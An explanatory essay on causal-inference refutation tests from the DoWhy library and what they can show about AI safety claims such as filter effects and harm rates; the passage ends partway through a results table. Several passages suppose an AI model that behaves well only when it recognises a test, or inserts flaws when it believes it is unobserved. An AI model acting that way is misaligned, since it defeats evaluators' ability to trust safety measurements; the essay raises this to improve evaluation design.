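# Refutation tests for AI safety claims: what placebo treatments, random common causes and data subsets can and cannot show

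## What the three tests do and what an assurance claim says

A refutation test checks a finished analysis. An analyst changes the data or the method so that the right answer is known in advance, then runs the analysis again to see whether it gives that answer. Suppose a study finds that a drug cures patients. If the same calculation still shows an effect after someone shuffles the record of who took the drug, something in the study is wrong. These tests come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, and many people encounter them through DoWhy, an open-source Python library that began at Microsoft Research. Three of DoWhy's tests take about one line of code each. One replaces the treatment with a placebo, another adds a random variable to those the analysis adjusts for, and the third repeats the estimate on a random subset of the data.

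Developers of AI systems make safety claims that could use checks of this sort. A company tells a regulator that its chatbot rarely helps anyone build a weapon, or that a new filter reduces harmful answers, and the regulator has to rely on an analysis that someone else ran. The three tests are appealing for checking such claims because they are automatic, take little effort to run, and end in a pass or a fail. Whether they suit this purpose depends on what the tests compute and what a safety claim asserts.

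### Helmets, injuries and the four steps

Comparing cyclists who wear helmets with cyclists who don't will not settle whether helmets prevent head injuries, because cautious people wear helmets more often and also crash less. In this example, wearing a helmet is the *treatment* and a head injury is the *outcome*. Caution is a *confounder* because it influences both the treatment and the outcome, which distorts the apparent effect.

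An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A town has 1,000 cautious cyclists, 800 of whom wear helmets, and 1,000 reckless ones, 200 of whom do. In a year, 1 per cent of cautious riders with helmets injure their heads, against 2 per cent of those without. For reckless riders the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. Across the whole town, 18 of the 1,000 helmet wearers are injured, against 84 of the 1,000 other riders, so helmets seem to prevent 6.6 head injuries per hundred riders. The true figure is 3, which is the average of one per hundred among cautious riders and five per hundred among reckless riders, since the two groups are the same size.

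That 3 is the *average treatment effect*, written here as a reduction. It is the difference between the average outcome if everybody wore a helmet and the average outcome if nobody did. The usual notation is E[Y | do(T=1)] − E[Y | do(T=0)], where Y is the outcome, T is the treatment and E is an average. The "do" means that someone sets the treatment rather than observing who takes it. A *causal graph* shows the assumptions behind this, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the arrows go from caution to helmet, from caution to injury, and from helmet to injury.

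Sharma and Kiciman (2020), in *DoWhy*, divide every causal analysis into four steps. The analyst first *models* the problem by drawing the graph. The software then *identifies* the effect by using the graph to turn the causal question into a formula containing only quantities that can be calculated from the data. For the helmets, the formula compares wearers with non-wearers separately among cautious and reckless riders, then averages the two differences over the town. The third step is to *estimate* the formula's value from the data, by regression, matching, weighting or some other method. The fourth is to try to *refute* the estimate.

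A *propensity score* is the chance that a person with given characteristics takes the treatment. In the town, it is 0.8 for cautious riders and 0.2 for reckless ones. Propensity score weighting divides each treated person's outcome by that chance, and each untreated person's outcome by the chance of going untreated. The 8 injured cautious wearers count as 10, and the 10 injured reckless wearers count as 50, which makes 60 in a town of 2,000, or 3 per cent. The same calculation for riders without helmets gives 120, or 6 per cent. The difference is 3 percentage points, which is the correct effect.

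### Why a fourth step exists

Analysts can check a prediction model by cross-validation, which means hiding part of the data, predicting it from the rest and counting the errors. A causal estimate has no equivalent check, because the effect being estimated never appears in the data. If a cyclist wore a helmet last year, for example, nobody saw what would have happened to them without it. *Introduction to DoWhy*, published by PyWhy, the open-source group that now maintains the library, says that cross-validation is possible only when the analyst has data in which someone set the treatment, as in a randomised trial.

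*DoWhy* (Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using simulated data in which a treatment works entirely through an intermediate variable, called a *mediator*. An analyst who mistakes the mediator for a confounder will adjust for it, which removes the effect under study. The estimate is then zero with a narrow margin of error, although the true effect is 10. More data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the data alone, because knowing which variable causes which has to come from outside the data.

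In another example, the analyst adjusts for a variable that affects the treatment but does not directly affect the outcome. The estimate then varies widely from sample to sample, so the analyst can at least see that something is wrong. But a badly chosen estimator would produce the same variation, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which is the cause.

Sharma and colleagues make a modest claim for their tests, which check conditions that a sound analysis must meet. An analyst can reject an analysis that fails them, but one that passes them all may still be wrong.

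### The tests as procedures

In the *placebo treatment test*, the software replaces the treatment column with one unrelated to the rest of the data. According to DoWhy's reference pages, it fills the column with random values by default. With the "permute" option, it shuffles the real values among the rows, so the number of treated people stays the same. The estimator then runs on the altered table, with the outcomes and confounders unchanged. Over many repeats, each with a new placebo, the estimates should centre on zero.

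The *random common cause test* keeps the treatment unchanged. DoWhy's source code draws one normally distributed random number for each row, adds these numbers to the list of confounders as a new column called "w_random", and re-estimates the effect. It repeats this as many times as the user requests and reports the average estimate. Because the new variable is pure noise, adjusting for it should not change the estimate. The sample code on the library's front page, PyWhy's *DoWhy*, ends with this test, so it is probably the first one most newcomers run.

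The *data subset test* repeats the estimate on a random fraction of the rows, often 80 or 90 per cent. Again, the estimate should stay about the same.

All three tests end in a p-value. A small p-value usually counts in a study's favour, but in these tests it means failure. PyWhy's *Refuting Effect Estimates* sets the threshold at 0.05, below which there is "some problem with the estimator". For the random common cause test, the code checks whether the original estimate could plausibly belong among the repeats. For the placebo test, it checks whether zero could. A large p-value means only that the repeats did not contradict the expected answer.

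PyWhy's documentation sorts the tests by what they do to the true effect. A *nullifying* change, such as the placebo, makes it zero. An *invariant* change, such as adding noise or dropping rows at random, should leave the estimate unchanged. The analyst knows the right answer after a nullifying change, but can only compare the result of an invariant change with the original estimate. The helmet analyst who forgot to account for caution would therefore be reassured to see the faulty estimate of 6.6 stay stable.

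Sharma and colleagues draw another line, borrowed from software testing. They class the placebo test as an "integration" test, one that runs the whole analysis and can in principle expose an error in any part of it, whether in the graph, the estimator or the code, though without revealing which. The subset test is a "unit" test of the estimation step alone. They put the random common cause test in neither class. (It changes the list of confounders, which looks like a change to the model, but the added variable is harmless by design, so what gets exercised is mostly the estimator.)

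None of these tests covers a real but unmeasured confounder. DoWhy has separate tools for that, which PyWhy classes as sensitivity analysis. In PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_refuters package*, the user specifies how strongly an imaginary confounder affects the treatment and the outcome, and the software calculates how far the estimate would shift. The result is a range of estimates that depends on the specified strengths, and the analyst has to judge whether those strengths are plausible.

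### What the output looks like

PyWhy's *Applying refutation tests to the Lalonde and IHDP datasets* is the official worked example. IHDP stands for the Infant Health and Development Program, which offered support to families of infants. The data describe each child by 25 characteristics, such as birth weight, the mother's age and whether she smoked in pregnancy. The notebook treats all 25 as confounders and estimates the effect as 4.03 using propensity score weighting.

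Two copies of this notebook are in circulation, one made with version 0.8 of the library and one with a later release. Both start from the same estimate but differ after that.

| | Version 0.8 | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 4.0287 | 4.0287 |
| Placebo treatment (shuffled) | −0.025 (p = 0.90) | −0.436 (p = 0.10) |
| Random common cause | 4.0299 (p = 0.92) | 4.0287 (p = 1.00) |
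| Random 80 per cent of the data | 4.0211 (p = 0.96) | 4.0289 (p = 0.90) |

Every line is a pass, but the random common cause line in the later release is odd because the new estimate matches the old one to 14 decimal places. Adding noise should change the estimate slightly. By default, DoWhy's weighting method computes propensity scores by logistic regression, and a regression with a 26th column of random numbers will find some slight accidental pattern in it, which shifts the scores and therefore the estimate. In PyWhy's version 0.8 copy, for example, the estimate went from 4.0287 to 4.0299.

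The most likely explanation is that the later release never recomputed the scores. The weighting method stores them in a named column of the data table, and the random common cause test works on a copy of that table. If the copy already contains the scores and the estimator uses them, the random variable is in the table but never enters the calculation. This is an inference from the output and the settings, but the notebook's second dataset supports it. The estimated effect there of a job-training programme on the earnings of 445 people was about 1,640 dollars, and the random common cause test returned the same estimate to ten decimal places.

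Reusing the old propensity scores would also explain the placebo line. Shuffling the helmet records of the imaginary town gives placebo helmets to about half of the cautious riders and half of the reckless ones, so the correct propensity score becomes 0.5 for everybody. If the analysis still uses the old scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted injury rate is 11.6 per cent with placebo helmets and 4.3 per cent without them, an apparent effect of more than seven percentage points from shuffled labels.

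The placebo effect of −0.436 in the notebook still passed because the test compares zero with the spread of single repeats, not with the uncertainty of their average. All the p-values in the later copy are even hundredths, which is what a two-sided count over a hundred repeats would produce. If that is how they were calculated, p = 0.10 means that about five of the hundred repeats came out above zero and the rest below. If the repeats also follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.27, and their average should lie within a few hundredths of zero when the estimator is sound. The reported average is about sixteen standard errors from zero. An analyst who reads only the p-values would see no problem and miss two reasons, visible in the estimates, to check the code.

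(The IHDP file also lists, for every child, the outcome under the condition that the child did not experience. The statistician Jennifer Hill simulated the outcomes in 2011 so that researchers could score their methods. Anyone with the file can therefore work out the true effect, but the notebook makes no use of those columns. Real data have no such columns.)

### Effect, level and absence claims

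An *assurance claim* is a statement that a system has a safety property, offered with evidence to someone who must rely on it. A *safety case* arranges such claims into a single argument. Its main claim is that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Other claims support the main one, and evidence supports those claims. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms wrote safety cases long before AI developers adopted the format.

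The claims differ in logical form, and the form decides what a refutation test can get hold of.

A developer makes an *effect claim* by stating that a safeguard lowers harm by some amount. For example, it might claim that a filter in front of the chatbot cuts the share of dangerous requests that receive a useful answer from 12 per cent to 2 per cent. Like the helmet question, this claim compares outcomes with and without a treatment. Here the treatment is the filter, and the outcome is a useful answer to a dangerous request.

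A *level claim* says that the rate of harm is below some figure, for example that fewer than one dangerous request in 10,000 gets a useful answer. The rate is a single average, E[Y], over all the requests the system will receive.

An *absence claim* is a claim that the system has no hidden harmful tendency, for example that believing it is unobserved would never lead a coding assistant to insert a flaw into a program. The claim covers every situation the assistant might encounter, not an average over them, so one counterexample refutes it.

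The placebo test does not apply to the level claim, because the data are a set of requests with a verdict on each answer, and there is no treatment column to shuffle. One could add a second chatbot and treat the choice of chatbot as the treatment, but that would test a different claim, about the difference between the two. An effect can be large and real while the level claim is false. For example, a filter might cut the rate from 12 per cent to 2 per cent, which is still 200 times the one in 10,000 that the level claim allows. The test does not apply to the absence claim either, because a hidden tendency is a property the system has or lacks, not a treatment given in some runs and withheld in others.

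The other two tests apply only in part. The random common cause test needs an analysis that adjusts for something, and a level claim involves adjustment only when the evaluator reweights the test requests to resemble real traffic. The evaluator could then add a random variable to the weighting model. The subset test can be run on any measured number. For a level claim, it shows how much the measured rate varies with the choice of requests. If an absence claim rests on a record without incidents, every subset will also have no incidents, whether or not the claim is true.

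Safety cases usually mix the three forms. For example, a developer may argue that harm will stay below some figure, based on the measured effect of a filter and the assumption that the model does not shape its answers to get past it. A perfect placebo result would support only the claim about the filter's measured effect.

### Recomputing and rerunning

DoWhy's tests are all *recomputation checks*. They reanalyse results already collected, without going back to the infants or their mothers. An AI evaluator can do the same with a table of transcripts and verdicts. But the evaluator also has the system at hand, so they can run the model again under changed conditions, which is a *rerun check*.

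The word "placebo" can be confusing because it covers both recomputing an estimate from existing data and rerunning the experiment. A sugar pill in a drug trial is part of a rerun, since patients take it and doctors observe what happens. DoWhy's placebo test is a recomputation that shuffles the treatment column. For the chatbot filter, the recomputation shuffles the labels that record which transcripts had the filter switched on. The rerun sends the requests through again with a dummy filter that handles them in the same way but blocks nothing.

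Rerunning the evaluation with a dummy filter can detect effects that shuffling the labels cannot. For example, the real filter might wrap each request in a few words of extra text that alone make the chatbot more careful. A dummy filter that adds the same words would then also lower the rate of harmful answers, and the evaluator would learn that blocking accounts for less of the reduction than they had thought. Shuffling the labels would show an effect of about zero and would not reveal the influence of the extra text.

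The expected result is less certain with a dummy filter than with a shuffled column. A shuffled column has no connection to the outcome because a random number generator set its order. A dummy filter has no effect only if the evaluator is right about everything the model might react to, which in some cases includes signs that the run is a test.

### Experiments and observations

Most AI evaluations are experiments, unlike the problems for which Sharma and Kiciman wrote DoWhy. Cyclists decide for themselves whether to wear a helmet, whereas an evaluator decides which requests pass through the filter and can run every request both with and without it. Because the evaluator assigns the treatment, no confounder can influence it. That leaves little to adjust for, and the random common cause test, which adds noise to the list of confounders, addresses a problem that the design has already removed.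 The remaining doubts are whether the requests resemble real use and whether the verdicts on the answers are correct.

Some comparisons are still observational. Two released chatbots differ in size, training data, release date and safety training, so a reader cannot tell from a gap in their harm rates alone which difference caused it. Usage logs are even harder to interpret. Suppose a developer applies a stricter filter to accounts that have already drawn complaints. Those accounts send more dangerous requests than the rest, and some get through. The logs may then show more harmful answers to those accounts than to the others, even though the stricter filter blocks more of any given set of requests.

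## What each test can and cannot detect in principle

An analyst who ran all three tests on those usage logs would almost certainly see all three pass, and would still wrongly conclude that the stricter filter lets more harm through. The tests would pass just as often on logs where that conclusion was right, so passing is no evidence for it.

In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023) develop this observation into a general theory. They wrote it for political scientists after collecting 110 such tests from four leading journals, but it applies to any pass-or-fail check.

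### When a pass counts as evidence

The *size* of a test is the chance that it fails even though the assumptions of the analysis hold. Its *power* is the chance that it fails when a particular fault breaks them. A pass is evidence for the assumptions only if power exceeds size. Eggers and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule:

odds after the tests = odds before × [p₀ˣ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [p₁ˣ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ]

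The odds are those of a sound analysis against a faulty one. The analyst runs n tests and x of them fail, p₀ is the size and p₁ is the power. (The formula assumes that the tests are independent and share the same size and power.)

If a test has a size of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the analysis by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and a failure divides them by 16. If the power is only 10 per cent, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.06, which is hardly worth reporting. If power equals size, a pass leaves the odds unchanged, and so do twenty passes. DoWhy's hundred repeats count as one test because they all reuse the same data and contribute to a single p-value.

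A test's power differs from fault to fault, so the power of a placebo test can only be stated for a specific fault. A failed test also does not prove that the fault is present. Eggers and colleagues imagine an experimenter who assigns treatment within matched pairs by flipping a coin, and then finds that the two groups differ more than a fair coin would usually make them. A weighted coin would fit the data better, but weighting a coin appears to be impossible, so a fair coin is still the more likely explanation.

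### What a placebo has to share with the real analysis

Any estimate is the sum of three things: the true effect, the *bias* (the error that would remain with unlimited data) and the sampling error. The same is true of the estimate from a placebo analysis. Eggers and colleagues give three conditions that keep the size of the test at its stated level:

- The treatment has no average effect in the placebo analysis.
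- If the original analysis is free of bias, so is the placebo analysis. They call this the linked bias assumption.
- If the original analysis has the right standard errors, so does the placebo analysis. This is the linked distributional assumption.

Those conditions prevent false alarms. The test can detect bias only if the placebo analysis is biased whenever the original analysis is.

Their main example is a study of Russian television in Ukraine by Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas. Before Ukraine's 2014 election, transmitters in south-west Russia broadcast pro-Russian news over the border, and precincts with a better news signal gave more votes to pro-Russian parties. Television may have influenced the vote, but the signal may also have been best in places that already leaned towards Russia.

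As a placebo, Peisakhin and Rozenas used the signal for Russian sports channels, which came from different transmitters. Watching sports presumably doesn't change how people vote. If places with good reception were just more sympathetic to Russia already, good sports reception should also have gone with pro-Russian voting, and it did not. They also found that the quality of the news signal had no relation to support for Russia among Ukrainians with satellite dishes, who don't depend on the signal from the ground.

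Both placebos rest on disputable assumptions. Sport has affected politics in other countries, so sports broadcasts might have an effect of their own. Russia might have sited its sports transmitters strategically but not its news transmitters, in which case the placebo could fail even if the original study was sound. Satellite owners may be richer and more mobile, so the confounding might be weaker among them and the test less likely to detect it. The sports comparison also has to hold the news signal constant, because features such as hills can affect both signals, and the sports signal would otherwise pick up the effect of the news.

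The link between the two biases is usually a matter of judgement like this, but Egami (2018), in *Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity*, proves one. He studied whether attacks on refugees in one German county lead to attacks in neighbouring counties. Neighbours share many conditions that no dataset records, and these could make attacks cluster without any spreading. His placebo outcome is the county's own record from an earlier period. He shows that, when the same causal arrows repeat from one period to the next, hidden confounding is absent if and only if that earlier record is unrelated to the treatment, given the variables in the analysis. After he corrected for the bias, attacks appeared to spread only to areas with a high proportion of school dropouts.

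An analyst who trusts the link enough can subtract the placebo's bias from the original estimate, but this requires the two biases to be equal. *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes* (2023) relaxes that requirement. The analyst chooses a range for how the two biases compare and a range for any effect the placebo itself has, and gets a range of estimates. On data from an American job-training programme, reasonable ranges produced an interval that contained the estimate from a randomised experiment.

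### Shuffled labels

DoWhy's placebo shares nothing with the real treatment except its name and, at most, its number of treated rows. A hypothetical evaluation illustrates the consequences.

A developer gives a chatbot 1,000 dangerous prompts before safety training and a separate 1,000 afterwards. The chatbot gives harmful help on 200 prompts in the first batch and 24 in the second, so harmful compliance falls from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent, an effect of 17.6 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/1,000 + 0.024 × 0.976/1,000), or about 1.35 points. The effect is thirteen standard errors from zero, so the developer can rule out chance as the explanation.

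But suppose that training did nothing and the two batches simply differ. Some prompts are subtle, and the chatbot gives harmful help on 22.2 per cent of them. Others are crude, and it gives harmful help on only 0.2 per cent. Crude prompts make up a tenth of the first batch and nine-tenths of the second, and nobody recorded which were which. The expected rates are then 20 per cent and 2.4 per cent, exactly as before. (A trained model that recognised the test, and behaved well only for as long as it lasted, could produce the same figures.)

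The placebo test pools the 2,000 verdicts, 224 of them harmful, and assigns the labels "before" and "after" at random. Each label gets about 112 harmful answers, so the estimated effect centres on zero. Its standard deviation is √(0.112 × 0.888 × 2/1,000), or about 1.4 points. These results depend only on the batch sizes and the total of 224, which are the same whether training worked or the second batch was easier. The placebo results therefore have the same distribution in both cases. This means the test's power to detect an easier second batch equals its false-positive rate, and a pass doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

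In DoWhy, the placebo test with a shuffled treatment has size and power both close to zero, so it rarely rejects an original estimate, whether sound or flawed. Its p-value depends on where zero lies among the estimates from repeated shuffles, and shuffling centres those estimates on zero. If an analyst instead drew one shuffle and applied an ordinary 5 per cent test, the test would reject sound and flawed estimates alike about one time in twenty.

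Adjusting for more confounders would not fix the placebo test. A shuffled treatment column is unrelated to the outcome and to every confounder, measured or unmeasured, so its true effect is zero whatever the analyst adjusts for. Sharma and colleagues list incorrect identification among the errors that a placebo treatment can expose, but this looks wrong for analyses that adjust for a list of variables. In their own mediator example, the faulty estimate was zero, and a shuffled treatment also gives zero, so the faulty analysis passes.

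The same expectation appears in applied work. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026), which runs all three DoWhy tests on a model of drivers' behaviour, treats a strong placebo effect as a sign of spurious associations in the data. But shuffling destroys spurious associations along with real ones, so they cannot show up in the placebo result. The paper also warns, correctly, that passing the tests does not prove causality.

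A placebo that shares the confounding would need new runs, in which the developer could put the second batch of prompts to the *untrained* chatbot. If those prompts are mostly crude, harmful compliance will fall to about 2.4 per cent without training, and the developer will know that the difference between the batches lowered the rate. This check will almost always detect such a difference, but it cannot detect a cause that operates only in the trained model.

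### A column of random numbers

The random common cause test has a misleading name, since the column that DoWhy adds influences neither the treatment nor the outcome. Its effect on the estimate follows from a piece of regression algebra:

estimate without W = estimate with W + γ × δ

W is the added column, δ is the difference in W's average between the two batches, and γ is W's coefficient in the regression that also includes the treatment. Statisticians normally use this formula to calculate the bias caused by a confounder that is missing from the data.

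Suppose W marks the crude prompts. Their share rises from 10 to 90 per cent, so δ is 0.8. A crude prompt is 22 percentage points less likely to get harmful help, so γ is −0.22. The product is −17.6 points, which is the whole apparent effect of training, so adding W as a column would bring the estimate to zero.

With random numbers, both factors are due to chance in sampling, and both are small. The averages of two sets of 1,000 standard normal draws typically differ by √(2/1,000), or 0.045. The coefficient γ is typically about 0.303/√2,000, or 0.0068, where 0.303 is the standard deviation of the verdicts within a batch. Their product, the shift, is about 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points. In general, the shift is about the standard error divided by the square root of the residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of rows minus the number of coefficients that the regression fits.

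The random column is also unrelated to the crudeness of the prompts, so adding it removes none of the existing bias. The developer will get an estimate of 17.6 points, give or take 0.03, whether the true effect of training is 17.6 points or zero.

In *A Beginner's Guide to Causal Inference with DoWhy*, Mendez runs the test on simulated data with a true effect of 1.0 and gets 1.005. If a hidden confounder had doubled the original estimate, the test would have returned about 2, and the estimate would have passed just as cleanly. Mendez tells readers that passing the tests cannot supply the assumptions that make an estimate causal.

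### Dropping a fifth of the prompts

The developer can predict the result of the subset test without running it. Let f be the fraction of prompts that the test keeps. An average over fewer prompts is noisier, which multiplies its variance by 1/f. But the kept prompts are part of the original batch, so the new average and the old one share most of their noise. The variance of the *difference* between them is only (1/f − 1) times the original variance. The typical movement is therefore:

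standard error × √(1/f − 1)

At DoWhy's default of f = 0.8, the estimate moves by half a standard error, or about 0.7 points. Keeping 90 per cent of the prompts moves it by a third of a standard error, or 0.45 points, and keeping half moves it by a full standard error.

All of these calculations use a number the developer already had. A random subset of the second batch is still about nine-tenths crude, so the estimate varies around 17.6 and remains biased. Reporting that the result was "robust to dropping 20 per cent of the data" is therefore another way of reporting the standard error.

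### What the tests do catch

The tests are still useful for detecting calculation mistakes, which are common enough to justify the one line of code needed to run a test.

Suppose a script correctly divides the "before" count by 1,000 but mistakenly divides the "after" count by 2,000. The reported effect of 18.8 points looks unremarkable. Shuffling the labels reveals the mistake, because the script then reports an effect of 5.6 points (112/1,000 minus 112/2,000) instead of zero. The stored propensity scores in PyWhy's notebook were probably the same type of fault.

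Shuffling also exposes an analysis that finds effects in noise. Suppose the developer sorts the prompts into 20 equal categories and reports the category with the largest fall. With 50 prompts per category in each batch, the standard error within a category under shuffling is about 6.3 points. The largest of 20 such chance differences averages nearly 12 points, so meaningless labels would produce a placebo "effect" of about that size. The analysis will therefore fail the test, provided the developer repeats the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the choice of category.

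More elaborate estimators rely on auxiliary models that predict who gets the treatment and what the outcome will be. *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* (2023) makes good use of placebo treatments to check whether a poor fit in those models is affecting the estimated effects. It also treats the near-zero results as a sign that the causal effect is "well identified", which does not follow. PyWhy's notebook *Iterating over multiple refutation tests* has the narrower aim of comparing how well the tests detect problems in a set of estimators.

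The random column and the random subset are better suited to finding instability. In *matching*, the analyst pairs each treated case with the most similar untreated one. Adding a column of noise changes which cases look similar, and dropping rows removes some of the partners, so an estimate that depends on a few chance pairings will change sharply. Regressions with too many variables are similarly unstable. With 60 rows and 50 fitted coefficients, one column of noise typically moves the estimate by about a third of a standard error, compared with a forty-fifth in the developer's evaluation.

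DoWhy's p-value is a poor guide to an estimator's instability. When an estimator is unstable, the repeated estimates scatter widely, so the original estimate is more likely to fall among them, which counts as a pass. Their average, which is the figure DoWhy prints, can also be close to the original even when the individual estimates vary widely. To assess instability, an analyst has to plot the repeated estimates or compute their spread, and ignore the pass or fail result.

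The spread can reveal some wrong standard errors too. If the developer's report gave a standard error of 0.3 points, shuffles that varied by 1.4 would show that someone had used the wrong formula. But suppose the developer built the batch from 50 templates, with 20 variants of each. Variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together, so the batch holds less information than 1,000 separate prompts would, and the true standard error could be several times 1.35. Shuffling single rows breaks up the templates, so the spread is still 1.4. Dropping single rows has the same weakness.

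A placebo test that keeps related units grouped together can detect the error of treating them as independent. Eggers and colleagues describe a dispute over whether shark attacks in New Jersey in 1916 cost Woodrow Wilson votes. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels had found that his support fell more in beach counties than elsewhere in the state, with a p-value of 0.01. That calculation treats counties as independent, although political events often affect a whole coast together. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall repeated the analysis on 593 combinations of state and election year in which no shark attacked anyone. They found a significant effect in 27 per cent of them, when a valid test would have found one in about 5 per cent. Measured against those placebo results, the p-value for New Jersey was 0.32. Shuffling the counties at random would have missed the problem because it would have split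 up the groups of coastal counties.

### Small tests pass easily

Even a placebo test that shares the confounding will often miss it if the sample is small. Suppose the second batch is somewhat easier, and the untrained chatbot would give harmful help on 12 per cent of the prompts in that batch instead of 20 per cent. The difference in prompts then accounts for 8 of the 17.6 points. If the developer runs the untrained chatbot on 1,000 prompts of each type, a standard 5 per cent test is almost certain to detect the difference. With 50 of each, the test detects it only about one time in five, and the rest of the time the developer reports "no significant difference" between the batches.

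The statistician Andrew Gelman complains on his blog that researchers routinely declare a model fine because the main result is significant and the placebo result isn't. But the two results may hardly differ. One reader gave the example of an effect of 2.5 and a placebo estimate of 0.5, each with a standard error of 1. The difference is only 1.4 standard errors, though the reader still thought the placebo made the effect more credible. Gelman agreed, but said his main worry was that people use the tests to dismiss reviewers' objections. Another reader described the worst case, in which the placebo estimate is larger than the real one but too imprecise to be significant, and the author treats it as zero.

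*An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests* (Hartman and Hidalgo, 2018) proposes reversing the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, the analyst assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. In an *equivalence test*, the analyst assumes the difference is too large to ignore and must collect enough data to reject that assumption. The analyst must first state a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. In the simplest version, the test passes if a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

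The developer's small placebo test could not pass with a margin of 5 points. At rates near 20 per cent, 50 prompts per batch give an interval of about 13 points either side of the observed difference, which exceeds the margin even if the two batches show identical rates. With 1,000 prompts per batch, the interval is about 3 points either side, so an observed difference of 1 point would pass.

Ordinary tests have the opposite problem in large samples, where even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Equivalence testing helps here too. Hartman and Hidalgo revisit a study of how turnout changed when Los Angeles moved some voters' polling places. The two groups of voters differed by only 60 yards in how far they had lived from their old polling places, but the difference was highly significant because the sample was enormous. With a margin of 98 yards, the groups pass as equivalent.

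The conclusion then depends on the margin. Hartman and Hidalgo recommend choosing it from knowledge of the subject and, where that is impossible, suggest a default of 0.36 standard deviations. This default would be too wide for the developer's chatbot. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 20 per cent has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the margin would be 14.4 percentage points. A batch of prompts that was easier by 14 points could fall within that margin and still account for four-fifths of the claimed effect.

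The developer's claim would provide a better margin. If the claim is that training cuts harmful compliance by at least 15 points, it holds only if a fault in the prompts accounts for no more than 2.6 of the 17.6 points measured. Ignoring sampling error in the 17.6, the developer would need about 1,300 prompts per batch to pass even with an observed difference of zero, and about 4,000 for an 80 per cent chance of passing when the batches are truly alike. Because people will disagree about margins, Hartman and Hidalgo also recommend reporting the smallest margin at which the data would pass, so that readers can judge whether it is small enough.

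Some defenders of ordinary tests reply that small samples also put researchers at a disadvantage, because they make the main effect harder to find. Hartman and Hidalgo accept this argument for studies that claim an effect, but not for those that claim a negligible one. Developers often claim a negligible effect, for example that a new feature did not raise the rate of harmful answers. A developer with 50 prompts could then easily pass both the main test and the placebo test.

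Eggers and colleagues consider equivalence testing a reasonable response to a common misreading, but point out that an imprecise placebo test is uninformative with or without it. *Seeking evidence of absence* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) finds that equivalence tests have low power to rule out many violations large enough to matter in practice, and suggests sensitivity analysis as a better option.

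### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst chooses the strength of an imaginary confounder, has no known correct answer to compare the result with, so it cannot be passed or failed. DoWhy's tool for this is called "add unobserved common cause". Despite the similar name, it differs from the random common cause test because the imaginary confounder is correlated with the treatment and the outcome by design, so δ and γ no longer arise by chance.

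DoWhy offers several versions. One simulates the hidden confounder. If the user doesn't choose the confounder's strengths, DoWhy takes them from the weakest and strongest measured confounders. Another version computes a *robustness value*, which is about 25 per cent for the developer's evaluation. This means that a hidden factor explaining less than a quarter of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome could not bring the estimate down to zero. A third version computes an *E-value*, which expresses the same idea as a risk ratio. To explain away a fall from 20 to 2.4 per cent, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of about 16 with both the treatment and the outcome, or a weaker link to one and a stronger link to the other.

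Those figures would be reassuring in a health survey, where few unmeasured habits are sixteen times as common among people who take a drug. But the crude prompts explain 64 per cent of the variation in treatment, so they meet the threshold even though they explain only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in the outcome. The two arms of an AI evaluation may even differ completely in some respect, such as the software version or the person who graded the answers. That factor then explains all of the variation in treatment, and no calculation on the data can separate its effect from the effect of training.

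The developer also has no measured confounders to compare with, so they have to choose a plausible strength based on how the team ran the evaluation. Hartman and Hidalgo recommend sensitivity analysis alongside their own tests, because tests on observed variables give no information about unobserved ones. *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) advises researchers to do sensitivity analysis before they run a study, and to simulate the study in more detail if the result is inconclusive. Before running the evaluation, the developer could still mix the two batches of prompts and divide them at random, which would remove the confounder.

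### Faults and tests

In the table, "spread only" means the fault appears only in the scatter of the repeats, where DoWhy's p-value can miss it. The last column gives a check with more power to detect the fault.

| Fault | Placebo treatment (shuffled) | Random common cause | Random subset | Better check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script divides one count by the wrong total | Yes | No | No | Recount by hand |
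| Analyst reports the largest of many category effects | Yes | No | Sometimes | Fresh prompts for the chosen category |
| Regression has too many variables for its data | Sometimes | Spread only | Spread only | Simpler model |
| Matching depends on a few pairs | Sometimes | Spread only | Spread only | Different estimator |
| Wrong formula for the standard error | Spread only | Hardly ever | Spread only | Independent calculation |
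| Variants of one template count as separate prompts | No | No | No | Shuffle or drop whole templates |
| Unmeasured difference between the batches | No | No | No | Untrained model on both batches |
| Analyst adjusts for a mediator | No | No | No | Knowledge of what causes what |
| Grader misjudges the answers | No | No | No | Second grader on a sample |
| Trained model recognises the test | No | No | No | New runs without the telltale signs |

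## How published studies and assurance documents have used the tests

Researchers who run these tests on learned systems mostly report that their estimates passed, but in two studies a test failed and exposed an unreliable estimate. In one of those studies, another estimate passed even though the study's own data show it is wrong.

*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) uses the tests most extensively. A neural code model is a language model that learns from computer programs and predicts the next piece of code. Palacio and colleagues trained several small ones on Java code from GitHub, including versions of GPT-2 and of an older design, the recurrent network, and also studied a ready-made BERT-type model. Their method, do_code, follows DoWhy's four steps. The outcome is usually *cross-entropy*, which measures how badly a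 model predicts a piece of code, and the confounders are features of the code such as its length and number of loops.

They asked seven questions and applied up to four refuters to each, drawn from the three tests and DoWhy's sensitivity analysis, which simulates a hidden confounder. The figures below are for a six-layer GPT-2 unless another model is listed in the row.

| Treatment | Estimate | Refuters | Conclusion drawn |
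|---|---|---|---|
| Code has a bug or a fix | −0.0002 | All four reported as robust | Bugs do not affect prediction |
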